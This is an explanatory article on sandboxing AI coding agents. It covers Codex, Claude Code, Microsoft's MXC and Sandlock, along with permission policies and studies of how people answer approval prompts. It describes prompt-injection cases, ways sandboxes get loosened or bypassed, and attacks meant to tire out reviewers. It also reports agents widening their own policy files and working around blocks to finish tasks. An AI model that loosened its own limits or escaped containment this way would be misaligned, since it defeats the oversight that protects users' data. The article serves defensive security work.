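This worked for files but not for the network. Codex pointed common tools at a proxy address where nothing was listening, but a program could ignore that setting and open its own connection. Windows Firewall couldn't block only those connections, because its rules can't match the extra identity. A rule for the developer's account would have blocked the developer too, and a rule for Python would have blocked every Python program.

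The current version therefore runs commands under one of two new local accounts, and the firewall blocks network access for one of them. OpenAI needed these separate accounts as well as a process sandbox. Creating the accounts requires administrator approval, which some companies don't allow. For those cases, OpenAI's *Windows* describes a fallback with the same weak network protection as the first version.

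Codex on Windows also has to write its file rules into the access lists of the developer's real folders. Wiesen says this can be slow and makes the rules hard to change, whereas on a Mac, Codex just generates a new profile. On Linux and macOS, the rules apply to a process and disappear when it ends.

Microsoft built the process isolation in MXC on AppContainer, the feature OpenAI had found too narrow. MXC sets the container's access from a policy written for the job, so the app doesn't have to declare a fixed set of needs. Holmwood found that MXC creates the process suspended, applies limits on things like the clipboard and desktop, and then lets it run. One of its three methods for limiting file access also edits real access lists, so MXC has to record its changes in order to undo them after a crash.

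Holmwood also found code for firewall rules that apply to a single container, which OpenAI had lacked. In mid-2026, though, Microsoft still listed filtering by host as unsupported on Windows. GitHub's Copilot CLI, another coding agent, had already adopted MXC's process isolation, according to Microsoft. Codex may be doing the same, since Navigara's log of Codex code changes shows an MXC option for Windows in September 2026.

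### Claude Code and Codex compared

Claude Code and Codex use much the same sandboxing tools on Linux and macOS but have different defaults.

| | Claude Code (October 2026) | Codex (June and July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on by default | No | Yes |
| What it confines | Shell commands and the programs they start | Shell commands, the programs they start, and Codex's own file edits |
| Reading | Nearly the whole computer | Nearly the whole computer |
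| Writing | The working folder and a temporary folder | The working folder and temporary folders |
| Network | No domains until someone approves them | Off |
| Native Windows | No sandbox | OpenAI's own sandbox |

Codex gives better protection than Claude Code to people who never open the settings. Claude Code users have to turn the sandbox on. Even then, if a required tool such as bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox unless it is configured to exit. With the permission profiles that OpenAI was testing in July 2026, Codex refuses to run a command if it can't enforce the profile's rules.

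Claude Code's sandbox also covers less of the agent than users may expect. Claude's tools for reading and editing files, its connectors and its hooks (commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points) all run outside the sandbox. If a developer blocks sandboxed commands from reading a password file, Claude's Read tool can still open it unless a separate permission rule prevents that. To cover everything, Anthropic suggests running all of Claude Code in a container or in Anthropic's sandbox runtime, which puts Seatbelt or bubblewrap around the entire process. Codex has a similar but smaller gap, since its permission profiles don't apply to connectors or browser tools.

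Both agents let sandboxed commands read almost anything, partly because build tools load files from all over the disk. Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to protect, so users have to list theirs. Codex's profiles can deny access to the whole disk and then allow only the project and the folders that common tools need. Such a profile is much closer to least privilege, but few people are likely to write one.

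#### Granting network access

When a command in Claude Code needs a new domain, the user can allow the domain for the session or permanently. In auto mode, where a second model reviews actions in place of the user, Claude lists the hosts each command needs. If the reviewer approves, only that command can reach those hosts, and only while it runs.

Codex asks before running a command that needs the network. A user can also turn on network access in the settings, but this gives commands unrestricted access unless the user turns on a separate proxy feature. Someone who only wanted to allow one package site could easily give commands access to the whole internet. Codex's web search is a partial substitute for network access, because by default it returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains and doesn't fetch live pages. When its own staff use Codex, OpenAI allows expected destinations,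 blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

#### Leaving the sandbox

Some commands can't work in a sandbox. When one fails, Claude Code may offer to run it again outside. The developer's settings determine who approves this:

- In manual mode, the developer gets a prompt labelled "Bash command (unsandboxed)".
- In auto mode, the second model decides.
- In the mode that bypasses permissions, nobody has to approve.

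An existing rule that allows a command also allows the retry without the sandbox. A developer who allowed every command beginning with "curl", a download tool, may not realise that the rule also lets curl run unsandboxed.

By default, Codex asks before running a command outside the sandbox. Users can have a model review eligible requests instead, or set Codex never to ask, in which case it must work within the limits they set. Some of these requests are probably routine, because Codex protects the .git folder, and saving a new version of the code requires writing to it. Claude Code protects only the hooks and configuration in that folder, so saving a version should work inside the sandbox.

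In Claude Code, a command that needs access to just one more folder gets the developer's full access if it runs outside the sandbox. Anthropic recommends adding the folder to the sandbox's writable paths instead, if that would solve the problem. Users can also turn off unsandboxed retries, so that only commands they have listed as exceptions can run outside the sandbox.

### Sandlock

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a Linux sandbox designed for agents that run many short commands. An agent may start dozens a minute, so even a quarter of a second of setup for each one adds up. Sandlock doesn't require administrator rights, and Wang's company publishes the code.

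Sandlock divides rules by when it can check them. Some are fixed before the command starts, such as which folders it may write to. Sandlock passes these to Landlock and seccomp, and the kernel enforces them on its own. Other rules depend on what the command does while running, such as which address it connects to. For these, the kernel pauses the system call and notifies a supervisor, a program outside the sandbox.

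If the command tries to connect to a server, the supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and uses it to make the connection itself. This way, another part of the program can't redirect the connection by changing the address after the check. Sandlock refuses any call it can't check safely.

The supervisor can also tighten the rules partway through a run. Installing packages requires the network, but running the tests afterwards may not. Sandlock can detect when the test program starts and cut off the network from then on. Wang and Zheng caution that a program's name is only a hint, since malicious code can rename a tool or write its own version.

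Sandlock can also make file changes reversible. It redirects the command's writes to a separate layer, but the command runs as if the changes were real. When the command ends, the user or agent can apply the changes, discard them or keep them for inspection. If an agent's clean-up script deletes the wrong folder, discarding the layer leaves the original folder untouched. Sandlock can't take back anything the command sent over the network. Wang and Zheng suggest holding outgoing web requests until someone accepts the result, but they haven't built this.

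Another feature splits a job into stages with different limits. One stage might read private data without network access, then pass its output to a stage that has network access but can't open the private files. This is a direct response to Willison's "lethal trifecta". Splitting the job doesn't remove the danger, because a hijacked first stage can still put anything into its output. Whoever designs the stages also has to divide the job sensibly.

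Wang and Zheng tested Sandlock on a laptop-class processor with 8 GB of memory. They ran a trivial command 20 times, and Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the median run time. Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock. They then tested Redis, a fast database, with 100,000 requests per run. Redis handled about 75,200 writes a second in Sandlock, against 75,500 without a sandbox. Read speeds were just as close, and both differences were within measurement noise. In Docker, Redis ran at about 76% of its unsandboxed speed.

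The Redis test used only fixed rules, so it didn't measure the supervisor's overhead. In a separate test where the supervisor handled every network message, the median round trip rose from 20 to 55 millionths of a second, while Docker added no delay. The increase is negligible for an agent that waits seconds for a model's answer, but it might matter for a program that exchanges millions of small messages.

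All ten of the paper's security checks gave the expected result. Sandlock blocked a read outside the permitted folders, for example, and a connection to an unlisted host. The checks confirmed that the rules took effect, but they didn't include an attacker trying to break out. Sandlock's memory limit is also weaker than the kernel's own, which matters more against hostile code than against a program with a bug.

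### From containers to separate computers

All of these sandboxes use the same kernel as the rest of the computer, so a serious enough flaw in that kernel could let code escape from any of them. The heavier options therefore put another layer between the code and that kernel. The start-up times below come from Wang and Zheng, who report measuring only Sandlock and standard Docker, so the other figures are rough guides.

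| Boundary | What an attacker must defeat | Start-up time | What someone must pass in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confined process | The host's kernel | About 6 ms with Sandlock, 30 ms with bubblewrap | Little, since the files and tools are already there |
| Docker container | The host's kernel | About 300 ms without administrator rights | An image with the tools, the project folder and any tokens |
| gVisor | gVisor's own kernel, then the host's defences | About 200 ms | The same as for a container |
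| Micro-virtual machine | Usually the guest's kernel, then the hypervisor | About 100 ms | A disk image, the project, tokens and a network connection |
| Full virtual machine | Usually the guest's kernel, then the hypervisor | Not compared | The same, often with a complete desktop |
| Remote computer | The cloud service's own boundary, and then a route to the user's PC | Not compared | The project, tokens and a network connection |

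A container combines namespaces and seccomp with its own set of files, called an image. It isn't automatically harder to escape than a well-configured process sandbox, since both depend on the host's kernel. Its main advantage is that it holds only the image and whatever the developer adds, so the developer's mail, for example, isn't there unless someone shares it. Codex's default sandbox, by contrast, exposes the developer's whole disk and blocks changes to most of it.

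Pirch and colleagues use the term "wrapper variants" for products that run an existing agent in this sort of enclosure, such as Docker Sandbox and Nvidia's NemoClaw. NemoClaw was one of the three agents they hijacked with hidden commands, despite its wrapper.

gVisor, from Google, puts a second kernel between the contained program and the host. This kernel is itself an ordinary program that handles most of the system calls, so a flaw in the host's kernel is harder to reach. The cost is slower system calls and some incompatibility, and Wang and Zheng point out that build tools can depend on small details of how a kernel behaves.

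A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a hypervisor keeps it apart from the host with help from the processor. Micro-virtual machines such as Firecracker leave out most of the simulated hardware to start faster. If the figures are even roughly right, Firecracker starts faster than Docker, so stronger isolation doesn't always mean a slower start. Wang and Zheng themselves recommend micro-virtual machines over Sandlock for services where hostile customers share the same hardware. Their comparison doesn't cover memory, but each virtual machine has to keep its own kernel in memory, while an extra process doesn't.

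Microsoft planned to add micro-virtual machines to MXC for agents that handle sensitive data or run untrusted code. In June 2026, Holmwood found two experimental versions in the source code, along with an option to use Windows Sandbox. To run anything in Windows Sandbox, MXC has to share a folder containing its own helper program, a copy of Python and another folder for instructions and logs. It also turns on networking. The virtual machine's strong boundary doesn't limit where the agent can connect, so that requires a separate rule. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, combines a full Linux virtual machine with seccomp and a list of allowed network addresses.

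Windows users can also run Claude Code in Windows Subsystem for Linux 2 (WSL2), which runs Linux in a virtual machine. But Microsoft designed WSL2 for convenience, and programs in it can open files on the Windows drives and launch Windows programs. Claude Code's sandbox can block those launches only if the user installs an optional seccomp filter.

#### Moving the agent off the PC

An agent on a remote computer shares neither a kernel nor a hypervisor with the user's PC. In Windows 365 for Agents, an attacker who takes over the Cloud PC controls a disposable machine. The user's local files are safe unless someone has copied them to the Cloud PC or left a connection open between the two machines. But the organisation has to pay for the extra computer, and the agent can't use programs or half-finished files on the user's own desktop.

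Codex's cloud version shows a good way to give a sandbox secrets and network access. It runs in containers that OpenAI manages, in two phases. During setup, the container can use the network and any secrets it needs to install software. OpenAI removes those secrets before the agent starts, and by default the agent works offline. An attacker who hijacks the agent therefore finds no secrets to steal and has no direct way to send data out.

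This works for the website's tests but not for publishing the site, which requires both a token and a connection. Once the developer gives a remote agent a token that can change the production server, running the agent on a separate machine no longer protects that server. It still protects the developer's mail and other projects, which is a good reason to prefer a remote machine for unfamiliar code.

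### How sandboxes fail

Most of the failures that Anthropic and OpenAI warn about can happen without anyone breaking through the sandbox boundary. People loosen settings to get a tool working, and the documentation often shows them how. For example, Docker doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, so users can list Docker commands as exceptions. Those commands then run with the user's full access, and Docker can run instructions from a file that Claude is allowed to edit.

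File and network limits also depend on each other. Without a network limit, an agent that can read the developer's keys can send them anywhere. An agent with no file limit can get network access by altering a program or settings file that is later used outside the sandbox.

Installing a sandbox can weaken the security of the rest of the computer. Recent versions of Ubuntu, a popular Linux system, restrict the namespaces that bubblewrap uses, because ordinary programs could use them to attack the kernel. Anthropic tells users to make an exception for bubblewrap alone. OpenAI's *Sandbox* gives a command that lifts the restriction for every program on the machine. Anthropic's method takes slightly more work but is better, because it keeps the restriction in place for other programs.

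A shared folder can let an agent cause harm outside a sandbox that is otherwise working. An agent that can write to the website's repository can change its build script. The change does no harm while the script stays in the sandbox, but the developer may later run it in an ordinary terminal with full access. A virtual machine with a shared folder has the same problem as a confined process. Reviewing the changes before running them helps, as does building the site inside the sandbox.

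Existing permissions can also weaken a sandbox. If everyone can write to a folder on a Windows PC, Codex's sandbox can't fully protect that folder, so Codex warns the user.

Finally, the boundary itself may have a flaw. Microsoft cites research showing that language models are developing the ability to escape sandboxes, and gives this as a reason for offering stronger ones. Updates fix known flaws in a kernel or hypervisor, but an agent that handles valuable secrets shouldn't depend on a single layer of protection.

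Claude Code reads sandbox settings from project files as well as from the user, so a repository downloaded from a stranger can loosen the sandbox meant to contain its code. Before version 2.1.285, a repository's settings could turn unsandboxed retries back on even if the user had turned them off. The user's choice to turn them off now takes priority, and if an administrator requires the sandbox, Claude Code ignores repository settings that would loosen it.

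## Who writes an agent's permissions, and in what form

Someone has to choose the limits that a sandbox enforces. These are written down in a policy, a set of permissions for one agent or task that software outside the agent can read and enforce. For the website, the policy lets the agent edit the repository but only read the server's configuration. Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) gives developers one format for policies on Windows, macOS and Linux. Developers still have to work out what to put in a policy, and nobody can fully predict which files and websites an agent will need.

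### Keeping the policy out of the agent's reach

In a post about shared agents, Microsoft assumes that an agent "will eventually do the wrong thing", with or without an attacker's help. It therefore doesn't rely on any control in an environment the agent can inspect or influence, because the agent could bypass that control with a single tool call.

Suppose the developer saves the policy as a file in the website's repository, where the agent may edit everything. A test fails because the sandbox blocks a download. The agent adds the download site to the policy's allowed sites, just as it would correct any other setting in the project, and the next run starts with the looser policy. This can happen without an attacker or a flaw in the sandbox. To prevent it, the developer has to keep the file somewhere the agent can't write.

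With MXC, the program that starts a container supplies the policy, and code inside the container can't change it. How much this helps depends on what the developer puts inside. According to *Microsoft Execution Containers*, that can be model-generated code, a plugin, a tool, the agent's harness (the program that connects the model to its tools) or the entire agent. If only the commands run inside, the harness chooses each command's policy from outside. A hijacked model then can't loosen the policy from within, but it may be able to request a looser one for the next command. The harness needs a fixed rule for such requests, because an attacker may control the model making them.

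### A policy for updating the website

Suppose the developer works on a Windows PC that also holds the server's configuration file. The policy below is a simplified version of MXC's format, whose exact names have changed between versions.

```json
{
  "filesystem": {
    "readwritePaths": ["C:\\work\\website"],
    "readonlyPaths": ["C:\\tools", "C:\\deploy\\server.conf"],
    "deniedPaths": ["C:\\work\\website\\.env"]
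  },
  "network": {
    "egress": { "default": "deny", "allow": ["packages.example"] }
  },
  "timeoutMs": 1800000
}
```

- **readwritePaths** lets the agent read, change, create and delete files in the website's repository.
- **readonlyPaths** lets it run the build and test tools and read the server's configuration.
- **deniedPaths** makes an exception inside the repository for a file named .env, where web projects often keep passwords.
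- **egress** covers outgoing connections. The agent can reach one site, from which it downloads packages.
- **timeoutMs** stops the run after 1,800,000 milliseconds, or half an hour.

The agent has no access to anything the policy leaves out.

| The agent tries to | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Change the home page | Allowed | The repository is writable |
| Run the tests | Allowed | The tools are readable |
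| Read the server's configuration | Allowed | The file is readable |
| Change a setting in that configuration | Refused | The file is read-only |
| Read the key to another server, or the developer's mail | Refused | Neither is on the list |
| Download a package from packages.example | Allowed | The site is on the list |
| Send the code to any other site | Refused | The default is to deny |
| Delete every page of the website | Allowed | Write access includes deletion |

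This policy is stricter than the default sandboxes in Codex and Claude Code, which let commands read the developer's keys.

As the last row of the table shows, the policy covers resources but can't specify what the agent should use them for, so it allows an empty new home page as well as a good one. If the agent deletes the pages, the developer may not be able to restore them from the version history, which is normally in the same folder. The agent could also send the server's configuration to the package site if that site accepts uploads.

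CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026) points out that a sandbox can't control what a signed-in account may change on a remote service, so the policy doesn't limit what the agent can do there with a GitHub token the developer gives it. GitHub (2026) lets developers control whether Copilot's sandboxed commands can use their saved Git and GitHub credentials. Blocking that access removes one easy way for the agent to act through a developer's account.

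### How MXC turns a policy into a sandbox

MXC is an open-source library, and it runs entirely on the user's own machine. It works in this order:

1. The agent's maker builds MXC into the agent, using a toolkit for the programming languages Rust, .NET or Node.js.
2. For each job, the agent's program sends MXC a command and a policy.
3. MXC chooses the type of sandbox named in the request, or the system's default if the request doesn't name one.
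4. It translates the policy into the controls that this sandbox offers.
5. The operating system enforces those controls while the command runs, and MXC passes the output back.

Origin found that a single field in the request determines the choice in the third step, so the choice is simpler than Microsoft's descriptions may suggest. MXC doesn't assess how dangerous a command is, so the agent's maker has to decide when a job needs a stronger sandbox. The maker also has to prepare some of the stronger sandboxes separately, for instance by turning on virtual machine features.

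Microsoft announced an early preview of MXC on 2 June 2026. The company warned that some of the policies MXC generated were "overly permissive", so a developer could ask for the right limits and get looser ones. The preview didn't support denied paths on Windows, which would have left the .env file open. Microsoft removed the warning on 6 October and made MXC generally available the next day. By then, its documentation described denied paths as working on Windows.

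| Type of sandbox | Where it runs | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Process container | Windows 11, macOS and Linux | Stable |
| Linux container (LXC) | Linux | Stable |
| Session container | Windows 11 | Experimental before the October release; unclear since |
| WSL container, for Linux tools on Windows | Windows 11 | Experimental before the October release; unclear since |
| Windows Sandbox | Windows 11 | Experimental before the October release; unclear since |
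| Micro-virtual machine | Windows and Linux | Experimental |

The process container uses AppContainer on Windows, Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. On Windows, it requires Windows 11 version 24H2 or later.

A policy doesn't give the same protection on all three systems, because MXC can only use what each one offers. The clearest gap is on the Mac, where MXC rejects rules that allow or block particular hosts, so the website policy's exception for packages.example wouldn't work there. Microsoft's documentation suggests putting the list of hosts on a proxy instead. MXC's open rejection of the rule is better than ignoring it, because a developer might not notice an ignored rule.

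Microsoft's code reached the front page of Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, two days after its release. Simon Willison singled out this gap and noted that Anthropic's sandbox runtime supports lists of domains using the same Mac tools. Another commenter thought the real value of MXC was that it sets up three different sandboxes consistently, which is hard to do by hand. A third had almost no confidence in the code because its documentation read as if someone had told an AI model to make things work by any means. None of these commenters presented a security test, and one who claimed to have escaped the sandbox posted no evidence when asked. The doubts about the code still matter because a mistake in the translation step would weaken every policy that passes through it.

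### Which agents use it

At the October release, Microsoft listed Codex, GitHub Copilot, OpenClaw, Replit, LM Studio and Unsloth AI as supporting MXC. Millward (2026) reports in *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy* that Claude Code, Manus, Perplexity, Box and several others planned to support it too. The list is weak evidence of how well an agent is contained, because a tool that supports MXC doesn't automatically use every level of isolation, as Antipov (2026) cautions in *Microsoft посадила ИИ на короткий поводок. Windows получила цифровые клетки*.

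Nvidia's OpenShell, an environment for running agents that work continuously, is also on the list. Nvidia built the Windows version on top of MXC. OpenShell manages an agent's access to files, network connections and credentials, and MXC provides the containment. The makers of Hermes Agent, another open-source agent, planned to use both in their Windows app. Someone who installs such an app may therefore depend on MXC without seeing an MXC policy.

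### The agent's maker, the administrator and the user

The agent's maker knows which tools the agent calls and can test a policy before anyone else relies on it, but doesn't know where a particular developer keeps the server's configuration. Software can fill in some of these local details at run time. Sample code from Microsoft's preview finds the tools installed on the machine and makes them readable, makes the temporary folder writable, turns off the network and stops the command after 30 seconds. These settings are a reasonable starting point for running a small piece of generated code, but they don't include access to a project.

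Makers also have a reason to write permissive policies. Users complain when a policy blocks something they wanted, because the agent appears broken, but probably nobody will notice that a policy allows too much until something goes wrong.

An organisation's administrator is more likely to know which data is sensitive, and has the authority to protect it. GitHub lets organisations require the sandbox for Copilot and set policies that developers can't weaken. Microsoft has been building similar controls for other agents through Intune. In October, Millward reported that Intune policies for MXC's process containers were coming "soon". In November, Burgerhout described a preview in which an organisation's approved agents run under Intune policies and inside MXC. Microsoft's *A guide to governing local AI agents with Intune* (2026) advises administrators to find out which agents are on their devices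 and apply controls that match each agent's approved use.

"Approved use" still covers much more than a single task. An administrator can reasonably decide that no coding agent may open the payroll folder, but can't write a new policy each time one of a thousand employees asks an agent for something. Administrators' policies therefore work best as an outer limit, within which someone else narrows the agent's access for each task.

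Shared agents make the administrator's job harder. Microsoft notes that one agent may serve readers, operators and administrators at the same time, so a single policy would have to suit either the most trusted user or the least trusted one.

The user knows more than anyone else about the task and usually has the right to decide about the files involved. But few users could write the policy above, and even the developer might leave something out. For example, a policy for "Update the website" might omit a database that the tests need. In practice, users mostly set permissions by choosing a folder when they start the agent and by answering prompts as it works.

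### Recording what a tool uses

MXC has an audit mode that records which resources a tool accesses and uses the record to produce a policy for the Windows process container. This saves developers a lot of trial and error in working out what the tool needs. The sandbox is off during the recording, so Microsoft warns developers never to use audit mode on untrusted code.

Generating a policy from a recording suits a fixed tool, such as a test runner, better than an agent, because a test runner does much the same thing every time, whereas an agent may act differently from one run to the next. The recording may also include access the tool didn't need. If the test runner searched the whole profile for settings files, the generated policy could allow it to do so from then on. The developer should read the draft policy and remove any permissions that seem unnecessary.

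MXC can also run a container in enforcement, permissive or learning mode, but published accounts disagree about learning mode. In enforcement mode, MXC blocks actions that break the policy. In permissive mode, according to Antipov, it allows and records them. Antipov describes learning mode as blocking these actions and writing them to a report, while 快科技's *Windows要好好管AI了！微软正式发布MXC* (2026) describes it as recording them without blocking. If the second description is correct, a developer who relied on the first would be running an agent with no effective limits, so it is worth testing learning mode with a harmless forbidden action first.

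### Policies drafted by an AI model

No administrator has time to write a policy for every task, but an AI model can draft one from the user's request. If a developer asks for a new home page, for example, the draft can allow access to the repository but not to the developer's email.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025) built a system of this kind, *Progent*. Its rules can restrict both which tools an agent calls and the details of each call, so an agent might be allowed to send email only to one address. A model drafts the rules from the user's request and updates them as the task goes on, while ordinary software enforces them. The group tested Progent on three benchmarks, including AgentDojo, in which agents do tasks such as handling email and bank payments while attackers plant instructions in the material the agents read. The group reported strong protection against the attacks with little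 loss in the agents' ability to complete their tasks.

Updating the rules is the delicate part, because to revise them sensibly the drafting model needs what the agent has found so far, which may include the attacker's text. An attacker who can't get past the rules may try to make the model rewrite them. Shi and colleagues tested attacks designed for this and found that the drafting model resisted them well, but a determined attacker can keep trying new wording.

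Lillian Tsai and Eugene Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, avoid this problem by giving the drafting model only trusted information, such as the user's request, so text in a stranger's email cannot influence the policy. But the model must then write the policy without access to the email's contents. If Alice asks her agent to do whatever Bob's latest message requires, her request provides almost no information for drafting a narrow policy.

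*MiniScope*, by Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), gives the model less responsibility. It works out how an app's permissions are related, such as which ones include others, and uses these relationships to find a small set that covers the agent's intended calls. It then prompts the user for permission, much as a phone does. On artificial tasks based on ten popular apps, MiniScope added 1 to 6% to the agent's response time and chose narrower permissions than a method that left the choice to a language model. That result is a reason for caution about letting a model draft permissions alone, although these tasks may be tidier than real requests.

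It is unclear how far these results apply to coding agents. A call such as "send email" has a recipient that a rule can check, but a build command may start dozens of programs, and its text often doesn't show which files they will open. For such work, a model would have to draft the kind of file and network policy that MXC enforces, often by guessing. If the draft is too narrow, the task fails and the user finds out quickly, but if it is too broad, everything works and the mistake may stay hidden until an attacker or a careless command uses the extra access.

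### When a policy is too narrow

Small omissions from a policy can break ordinary work. Crabbox is a command-line tool that can run programs through MXC. According to its documentation, Windows PowerShell, the standard tool for typing commands on Windows, won't run in the container unless the policy allows access to the Windows user interface, even to display the name of the current folder. Few people would think to include this permission in a policy for running commands.

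After a few failures like this, the easiest fix is to allow access to the whole profile and the whole internet, but then the policy protects very little. A developer can avoid some of these failures by being strict only where a mistake would do serious harm. In the website example, making every build tool on the PC readable carries little risk, but write access to the server's configuration and read access to saved keys are worth refusing even if that occasionally interrupts the work.

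快科技 reports that Microsoft encourages agents' makers to notify the user when a policy blocks an action, so that the task doesn't fail silently. According to Millward, a blocked agent should be able to explain what it couldn't do, ask the user or an administrator to act where the system supports this, or choose a safe alternative. Letting the agent choose an alternative requires some care, because a model trying to finish its task may find a way around the policy that its author forgot to block.

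### Adding access partway through

Suppose the website's tests need a browser, which comes from a second download site that isn't in the policy. The agent's program can report the blocked connection and request access to that one site. It should build the request from the sandbox's record of what was blocked, because a description written by a hijacked model could make a dangerous request look routine.

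Granting the request usually means that the program has to run the command again in a new sandbox under the wider policy, because a running process on Linux can't loosen its own limits. This wastes little time for a test that takes seconds, but more for a job that has been running for an hour.

To avoid interruptions, one developer in the Hacker News discussion of Microsoft's code asked for a sandbox that starts with minimal access and lists blocked requests on a dashboard. The agent would carry on with other work, and the user could grant some of the requests later. Others suggested OpenShell and a tool called nono as partial answers. This design would suit long tasks with several independent parts. It would help less if the agent needed a blocked resource, such as a browser, before it could do anything else.

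### Permissions that expire

If nobody removes the extra permissions, a narrow policy slowly becomes a broad one. The developer makes additions that each make sense at the time, such as the browser's site on Monday and a second repository on Wednesday, and by the end of the month the agent can reach most of what the developer can.

The time limit in the website policy stops one run after half an hour, but the permissions remain, so the agent's program can start another run under the same policy a moment later. To make a permission expire, something outside the agent has to remove its line from the policy or stop applying it after a certain time.

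It is often better to end extra access when the task finishes than at a fixed time. A time limit can stop the agent halfway through a change and leave the website broken, or leave access open long after a short job is done. MXC makes it fairly easy to end access with the task for single commands, because the program supplies a policy for each run and can leave out the extra site next time. A session container can run many commands before the program removes it, so permissions granted at the start may remain until then.

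Cleanup can go wrong, especially where MXC has edited the access lists of real files and has to undo its changes. Crabbox disables this enforcement method by default. If a PC offers no alternative, Crabbox refuses to run the command unless the operator explicitly allows the method. Its documentation recommends doing so only on a disposable machine.

Letting a permission expire doesn't remove anything the agent has already copied, so the developer also has to change any password or key the agent could read.

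## Approval prompts and how people answer them

No policy covers every situation, so most agents can also use approval prompts, which show a person the proposed action and wait for an answer. Prompts are easy to add and don't require anyone to predict what a task will involve, but they protect people only if people read them. Studies from 2026 found that people approve many requests they should refuse. By that autumn, Claude Code used a second AI model to answer most requests by default.

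### Where the question comes from

Aravind (2026), in *AgentWall*, describes a small tool that sits between an agent and the computer and decides when to ask:

1. The agent proposes an action, such as running a command.
2. AgentWall compares the action with a list of written rules.
3. The matching rule is "allow", "deny" or "ask".
4. If it is "ask", the user sees the action and approves or refuses it.
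5. AgentWall runs or blocks the action and records the result.

In the website example, the rules might let the agent edit pages, block its access to the developer's saved keys, and require the user's approval before it deletes a folder. Many agents also offer an "always allow" option, which adds a rule so that the same prompt doesn't appear again.

The user never sees an action that a rule allows, so the rules matter as much as the person. Aravind ran 14 sample actions through AgentWall, and 13 got the intended decision. AgentWall should have asked the user about the other one, a command to delete a temporary folder. It refused the command instead, because the command began with the same characters as a forbidden command to delete the whole disk. A similar mismatch in an "allow" rule would let a harmful command run without the user being asked.

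### How many prompts a long task produces

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) breaks down 10,000 actions that Codex took inside OpenAI. Codex took 9,280 of them inside its sandbox, where it doesn't have to ask for approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user. A reviewing model refused seven of these, so a person in its place would have had to read about a hundred acceptable requests for each one to refuse.

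People become less attentive as they answer more prompts. In an experiment reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), people caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Suppose, for simplicity, that the rate drops from 17% to 5% right after the fiftieth prompt, and that a task with 200 prompts contains one dangerous request at a random point. The request has a one-in-four chance of being among the first 50 prompts, so the chance of catching it is ¼ × 17% + ¾ × 5%, or 8%.

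| Prompts in the task | Time to answer them | Chance of catching the one dangerous request |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 minutes | 17% |
| 100 | 27 minutes | 11% |
| 200 | 54 minutes | 8% |
| 720 | 3 hours 16 minutes | 6% |

The times are based on about 16 seconds per prompt, the median that *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured for an ordinary approval prompt. Few people will spend three hours answering prompts, so most click faster or turn the prompts off. Catching every dangerous request is also harder when there are several. Someone who catches each one 90% of the time has less than an even chance of catching all of seven.

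Sandboxes help because an agent doesn't have to ask permission for actions that stay inside one. *Beyond permission prompts*, an October 2025 post by Anthropic, reports that sandboxing cut prompts by 84% in the company's own use of Claude Code. With that reduction, a task with 200 prompts would have 32, and under the same assumptions the chance of catching the dangerous one would rise from 8% to 17%. That chance is still low, so most of the protection has to come from the sandbox.

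### What people approve

People were agreeing to permissions they hadn't read long before agents existed. In 2012, Android listed an app's permissions before installation. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and observed another 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions when installing an app. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. An agent's prompt is about a particular action, which should make it easier to judge, but it appears far more often than an installation screen did.

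Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the company's August 2026 figures. These rates are weaker evidence of carelessness than they look, because most requests are harmless. OpenAI's reviewing model, which isn't subject to fatigue, approved 99%. The steps users take to avoid prompts are more revealing. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses permissions altogether.

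Anthropic's experiment is better evidence, because it measured how people answered a request they should have refused. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's reviewing model blocked 89% of the same commands.

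The testers had less at stake than developers working on their own projects, and perhaps less reason to read closely. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make its model the default reviewer. But the gap is so large that the conclusion would reverse only if careless testers accounted for nearly all of it.

Developers say they are more careful than this. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee felt that reading every request defeated the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

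However, about three-quarters of them looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. People seem to have sensible limits in mind, but a long run of routine prompts makes it harder to notice when a request crosses one.

An attacker could exploit this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out or show them a harmless-looking summary.

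### What a prompt leaves out

Some approval prompts don't give even an attentive person enough information to judge the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review played a part in 105 of 290 incident reports. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it means running whatever is in that script.

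Hossain and colleagues tested how much the missing information matters. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send. The prompt looks fine because the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, but it doesn't show the earlier step in which the agent copied the invoices.

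The group gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, with one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
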